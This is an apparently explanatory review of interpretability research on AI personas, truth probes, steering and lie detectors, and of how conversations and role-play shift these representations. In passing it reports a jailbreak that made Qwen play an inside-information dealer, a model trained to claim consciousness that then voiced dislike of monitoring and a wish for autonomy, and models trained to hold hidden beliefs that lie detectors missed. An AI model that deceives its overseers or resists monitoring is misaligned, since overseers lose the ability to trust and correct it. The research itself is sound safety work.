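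The assistant is the best candidate for a persona that carries across contexts, because models return to it when the conversation returns to ordinary requests. After a jailbreak led Qwen to play a dealer in inside information, a series of practical questions brought back the assistant persona, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request half the time. For the evil persona, Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which different datasets led to similar internal directions, and other work in which models were hard to steer back. For the Aura persona, they cite an experiment in which training on 600 short examples of a model claiming to be conscious also led the model to express a dislike of monitoring and a desire for autonomy.

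Li and colleagues tested data in other formats and found weaker convergence on an evil region than earlier results had suggested. Other results suggest that personas change gradually. Qwen's position drifted steadily as it turned into Aura, with no obvious jump. *Story Imprinting* used system prompts to make a model more like a character who was sarcastic, wrote in lists and ended replies in French. In general, the more of these features the prompt included, the more often the model showed that character's habit. There could still be a border between personas, because the average would also rise if more conversations crossed it.

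Models can also play roles that match no region, such as Charles Darwin. Beckmann and Butlin regard these roles as shallow performances by a deeper persona. They cite evidence that playing Darwin leaves a model's internal representation of what is true mostly unchanged, while emergent misalignment alters it more broadly. The hypothesis needs a separate measure of depth like this one, because otherwise any counterexample could be dismissed as a shallow performance.

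A more direct test would push a model slowly away from the Assistant and back again. If there is a border, the model should leave and return suddenly, at different points. A smooth path that is the same in both directions would count against basins but not against the scaffold claim, since a structure can be reusable even if personas blend gradually into one another.

### What steering leaves open

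Most of the causal evidence for persona directions comes from steering. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this shows only that a direction can drive the output. In ordinary use, the model might represent malice in some other way or in several ways at once. The edited cache has the same weakness, because a strong enough shift towards the assistant might override a persona that the model normally infers from the transcript. A closer test would copy in cached values from a real conversation with the ordinary assistant, at their natural strength.

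Capping is more informative than a constant push because it leaves activations in the normal range unchanged and keeps the rest near values that occur naturally. But capping changes only what the direction captures. Lu and colleagues think the Assistant persona is probably not fully linear, and that the weights may encode parts of it that never appear as a direction in the activations.

Researchers can also test whether a direction explains differences in behaviour when they don't manipulate it. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which leaves its meaning largely intact. The malice scores of misaligned models still varied widely, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100. A model's position along the usual misalignment direction predicted these scores inconsistently, with a correlation of 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in a third.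 A direction fitted to predict malice from the original model's activations did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but these fell to 0.33 to 0.42 when the researchers paraphrased the questions. Removing a direction can therefore reduce misalignment even if the direction explains little about why some wordings provoke malicious answers.

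## How representations shift during a conversation

Researchers usually find the directions they use for steering and capping in short texts, then apply them to conversations of any length. This assumes that a direction keeps its meaning as the conversation grows.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction for factuality through several conversations, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. They started with yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question with both answers in turn, as if it had just replied, and recorded the residual stream at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe on these recordings to separate right answers from wrong ones. "Yes" was the right answer as often as "no",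 so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which word was used.

### The opposite-day control

The researchers first derived the direction from training questions asked without any earlier conversation. It worked well on new questions until they told the model it was opposite day and showed it two inverted answers. Wrong answers then scored as more "factual" than right ones, and the model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent.

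The model may still have represented the facts correctly. An assistant is normally expected to give the right answer, so a probe trained on ordinary questions may learn to detect the expected answer instead of the true one. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data but still labelled answers by whether they were factually true. They used the resulting direction to measure factuality in the later conversations.

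They summarise the results with a *margin score*:

margin = sum over questions of [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score, which is higher for answers that look factual. Suppose there are two questions, one about sound in space and one asking "Do you experience qualia?" (the felt qualities of experience), and that "No" counts as right for both. With invented scores, a conversation about consciousness might have this effect:

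| Question | φ("No") | φ("Yes") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, before | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Qualia, before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Sound, after | 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Qualia, after | −1.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

The margin falls from 8 to 2 but stays positive, even though the model's representation of the answers about qualia has reversed. Lampinen and colleagues therefore calculate separate margins for general questions and for questions about the conversation's topic.

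### What reversed and what stayed in place

They used two main conversations. In one, which came from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers presented the replies as its own. This is how accurately it then answered:

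| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The margins stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for each conversation's topic. On those topics, the stricter direction therefore tracked the model's answers rather than the facts, despite the opposite-day control.

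The results were similar when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could. The model's representations hardly changed after it appeared to have written a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them more, but much less than the conversations did. Having the claims in its own reply was therefore not enough to produce the full effect, and it seems to matter whether the model makes them in its own voice.

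The changes were also easy to undo. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakras much of the way back but also lowered the margin for general facts, even though 94.8 per cent of the answers to those questions were still right.

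To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues found another direction at the token just before the answer. Adding it without an earlier conversation made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the questions about chakras, but adding it after the chakras conversation made "no" more likely. Its effect hardly changed in the consciousness conversation. The experiment shows that a conversation can reverse an edit's effect, but not that answers depend on the factuality direction, which the researchers had measured at a different token.

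### Three explanations for the reversal

One explanation is that the conversation changed what the model believes. The argument between two copies of the model counts against this, because a real change in belief should persist when the speaker changes. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the model as playing a role.

Another possibility is that the direction always tracked which answer fits the text so far, rather than which answer is true. The opposite-day control rules out the simplest version, in which the direction reverses whenever the model is told to invert its answers. But a direction that tracks what the speaker would sincerely say next could pass this control and still reverse in the chakras conversation.

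Beckmann and Butlin favour a third explanation, that the direction means "true according to the current persona". They suggest that personas may share most of their circuits, with a few directions adjusting how those circuits work. This would use a model's limited capacity more efficiently than separate circuits for each persona.

Having the model play a character who lies could help distinguish the last two explanations. If the character is a swindler selling fake medicine, the claim "it works" should score high if the direction tracks the expected answer, but low if it tracks what the character believes, because the swindler knows the medicine doesn't work.

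To test whether a model's beliefs change when it plays a character, researchers need a way to read the ordinary assistant's view during the role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines this view, the *default belief*, as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. It keeps only questions that the assistant answers correctly, then tests whether nine probes can recover the default belief while the model plays a character who contradicts it. If a probe could do this reliably, the model would still represent the assistant's view during the role-play.

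The direction itself may also rotate during a conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at every turn of a discussion. Each direction was most similar to those from neighbouring turns, so the representation changed gradually. Lampinen and colleagues kept their direction fixed, so a negative margin could mean the model now represents truth along a different direction. Researchers could check this by fitting a new probe within the conversation, on general and topical questions together.

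### A preference direction that follows the persona

Work on preferences provides some evidence about lying characters. The direction described earlier, which gives high scores to creative writing in the assistant and to phishing in a malicious persona, comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to give each task a preference score. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations, using data only from the ordinary assistant.

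One test of whether the direction follows the persona compared replies to harmful requests with replies to harmless requests on the same topics. In Gemma's assistant persona, the replies to harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower on average, but in an evil persona they scored 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model still scored them lower from the same text, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

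The direction also affects choices. When the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 5 per cent at the negative end of the range to 95 per cent at the positive end, averaged over six personas. They could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which suggests that the direction does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

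This preference direction also separates true from false statements. In Gemma's assistant persona, true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, they scored 1.84 lower. A compulsive liar wants to say false things but needn't believe them, so the reversal is easier to explain as a change in what the character wants to say than in what it believes. A direction that seems to represent truth in an honest assistant may therefore represent approval. The opposite-day control should reduce this problem for Lampinen and colleagues' direction, but might not remove it.

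The personas share only part of this structure. The assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, while the two personas' actual preferences had a correlation of −0.15. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless replies shrank but did not reverse, and steering had no comparable effect. A probe trained on Qwen's assistant also barely predicted the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist.

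### Period beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used historical personas such as Charles Darwin. They compared falsehoods the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with falsehoods on the same topics that the person would have rejected. A probe that responds only to whether a statement is true should treat both kinds alike.

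On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of falsehoods the persona believed only from about 0.38 to 0.43. The starting score may be above 0 because the probe responds to how plausible a statement sounds as well as to whether it is true. Prompts and examples also had little effect on the model's representation of truth. Even so, in all 15 personas, the believed falsehoods scored higher than predicted from the scores of the rejected ones, both with prompts and after fine-tuning.

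The researchers then made the fine-tuned model assert a false claim that was accepted in the persona's time, and challenged it by saying that many experts disagree. The model defended such claims 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for accepted claims that were true. It often backed down while staying in character.

Other kinds of training had deeper effects. *Open Character Training* trains a model to follow a written description of a character, then on the character's reflections about itself. Models trained this way defended 62 per cent of the believed falsehoods, and their probe scores for these falsehoods rose by about 0.12. After training that caused emergent misalignment, probe scores for claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

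Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. They point out that the truth direction rotated after emergent misalignment (cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original) but hardly rotated after persona fine-tuning (0.97). However, Open Character Training rotated it further (0.40) while raising the scores of falsehoods less than emergent misalignment did. The amount of rotation is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed.

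### Whether answers depend on the truth direction

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families played a European scholar living in 1500. They labelled 41 to 89 per cent of the false claims believed in that period as true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the persona. The readings from their truth probes also shifted towards "true".

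Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 per cent. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods the model called true from 5 to 65 per cent, the largest reduction would still leave it at about 57 per cent. Ghosh also tried a probe at the answer position. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect.

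A probe can therefore predict a persona's answers almost perfectly without measuring what produces them. As with other removals, the model may have compensated for what was removed. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less confident about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), removing one direction from each of the 22 models tested eliminated *self-commitment*, the influence of a model's earlier answers on its answers to later questions. Some effects of a conversation may therefore depend on a single direction, even if the scholar's beliefs do not.

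### Why the studies disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that the representation of truth reversed completely, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that it stayed largely intact during role-play. Where they measured activations could explain part of the difference. Lampinen and colleagues measured them at an answer in the model's own turn, and Sturgeon and colleagues at the end of a statement in the user's turn. A model may be less likely to represent the user's words from its persona's point of view. Consistent with this, Gilg and colleagues found that the gap between harmful and harmless tasks reversed in Gemma's own reply but only shrank at the end of the user's message. But position can't fully explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

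The questions also differ in whether their answers depend on the speaker. The answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you" refers to. If the conversation has established a conscious character, "yes" is true of that character, so the reading along even a perfectly stable truth direction might reverse. Answers about the aether don't depend on who is speaking. This distinction best fits the conversation about consciousness, since claims about the powers of chakras don't depend on the speaker either.

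The conversations also contain repeated claims in the model's own voice, whereas a persona prompt mainly describes a character. A model might need to make such claims itself before its representation of them reverses.

The gap between Ghosh's findings and those of Sturgeon and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Both found that period falsehoods moved somewhat towards "true" on a truth probe, and Ghosh's result that answers hardly depend on the probe's direction explains how a persona can change what a model says while its truth representation changes little. The behavioural tests also differ in difficulty, because calling a claim true is easier than defending it when challenged. Researchers could find out how much each difference matters by testing the same claims in one model while varying the measurement position, the kind of persona and the amount of earlier conversation.

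### Persona signals during reasoning

Representations can also change within a single answer. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight "reasoning personas" in four open models as the models answered multiple-choice questions. Each persona corresponds to a stage of problem-solving, such as reading the problem (the interpreter), checking results (the verifier) or committing to an answer (the arbiter). The study measured how far the activation at every token lay along each persona's vector.

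They call the eight resulting curves a *polylogue*. On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start and the arbiter at the end, as expected if the directions track these stages. However, a direction that tracked only how much of the answer was complete could produce a similar curve.

To check the meanings, the researchers had another language model label each paragraph with a persona. In two of the four models, the directions matched the labels less well than a fixed ranking of the personas by how common they were. The polylogue also did not clearly predict correct answers better than scores along eight random directions. The eight vectors overlapped so much that they covered the equivalent of only two to four independent directions.

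The researchers then strengthened or weakened particular personas in the paragraphs where those personas seemed to matter most. Accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points in three models but fell by 14.5 points in Phi-4-reasoning. Each model answered 504 questions, so the smallest gain is about four more correct answers. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the layers and steering strengths using a different set of personas. Their results provide some evidence that the persona directions affect reasoning, but little evidence that each direction continues to represent the persona it is named after.

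### Consequences for probes and steering

A lie detector that reads a truth direction has to work when the model's answers are false. It can be tested during a conversation with questions whose answers are known, but those questions would have to cover the conversation's own topic, where the right answers may be hardest to establish. In the chakras conversation, the detector would have passed a test on general facts even though its readings for answers about chakras had reversed.

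Training a detector on more kinds of lying may not be enough either. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. When prompts told models to lie, all four worked better on the more capable ones. The researchers then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, which they verified in the models' written reasoning. On these models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities were much less accurate. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still performed well, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there.

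If truth directions depend on the persona, a detector may need to identify the persona first. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) proposes that probes aimed at persona states may carry over to new situations better than probes trained on activations from a particular dataset. If they do, some shifts would be predictable, as the idea of a semi-stable structure requires. Such probes would not help with a direction that the model's answers don't depend on.

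Steering needs a separate check, because an edit that worked in one long conversation can change the output in the wrong direction in another. Lampinen and colleagues' edit had its usual effect after the discussion of consciousness but the opposite effect after the one about chakras, and they could not have predicted the reversal from the first result.
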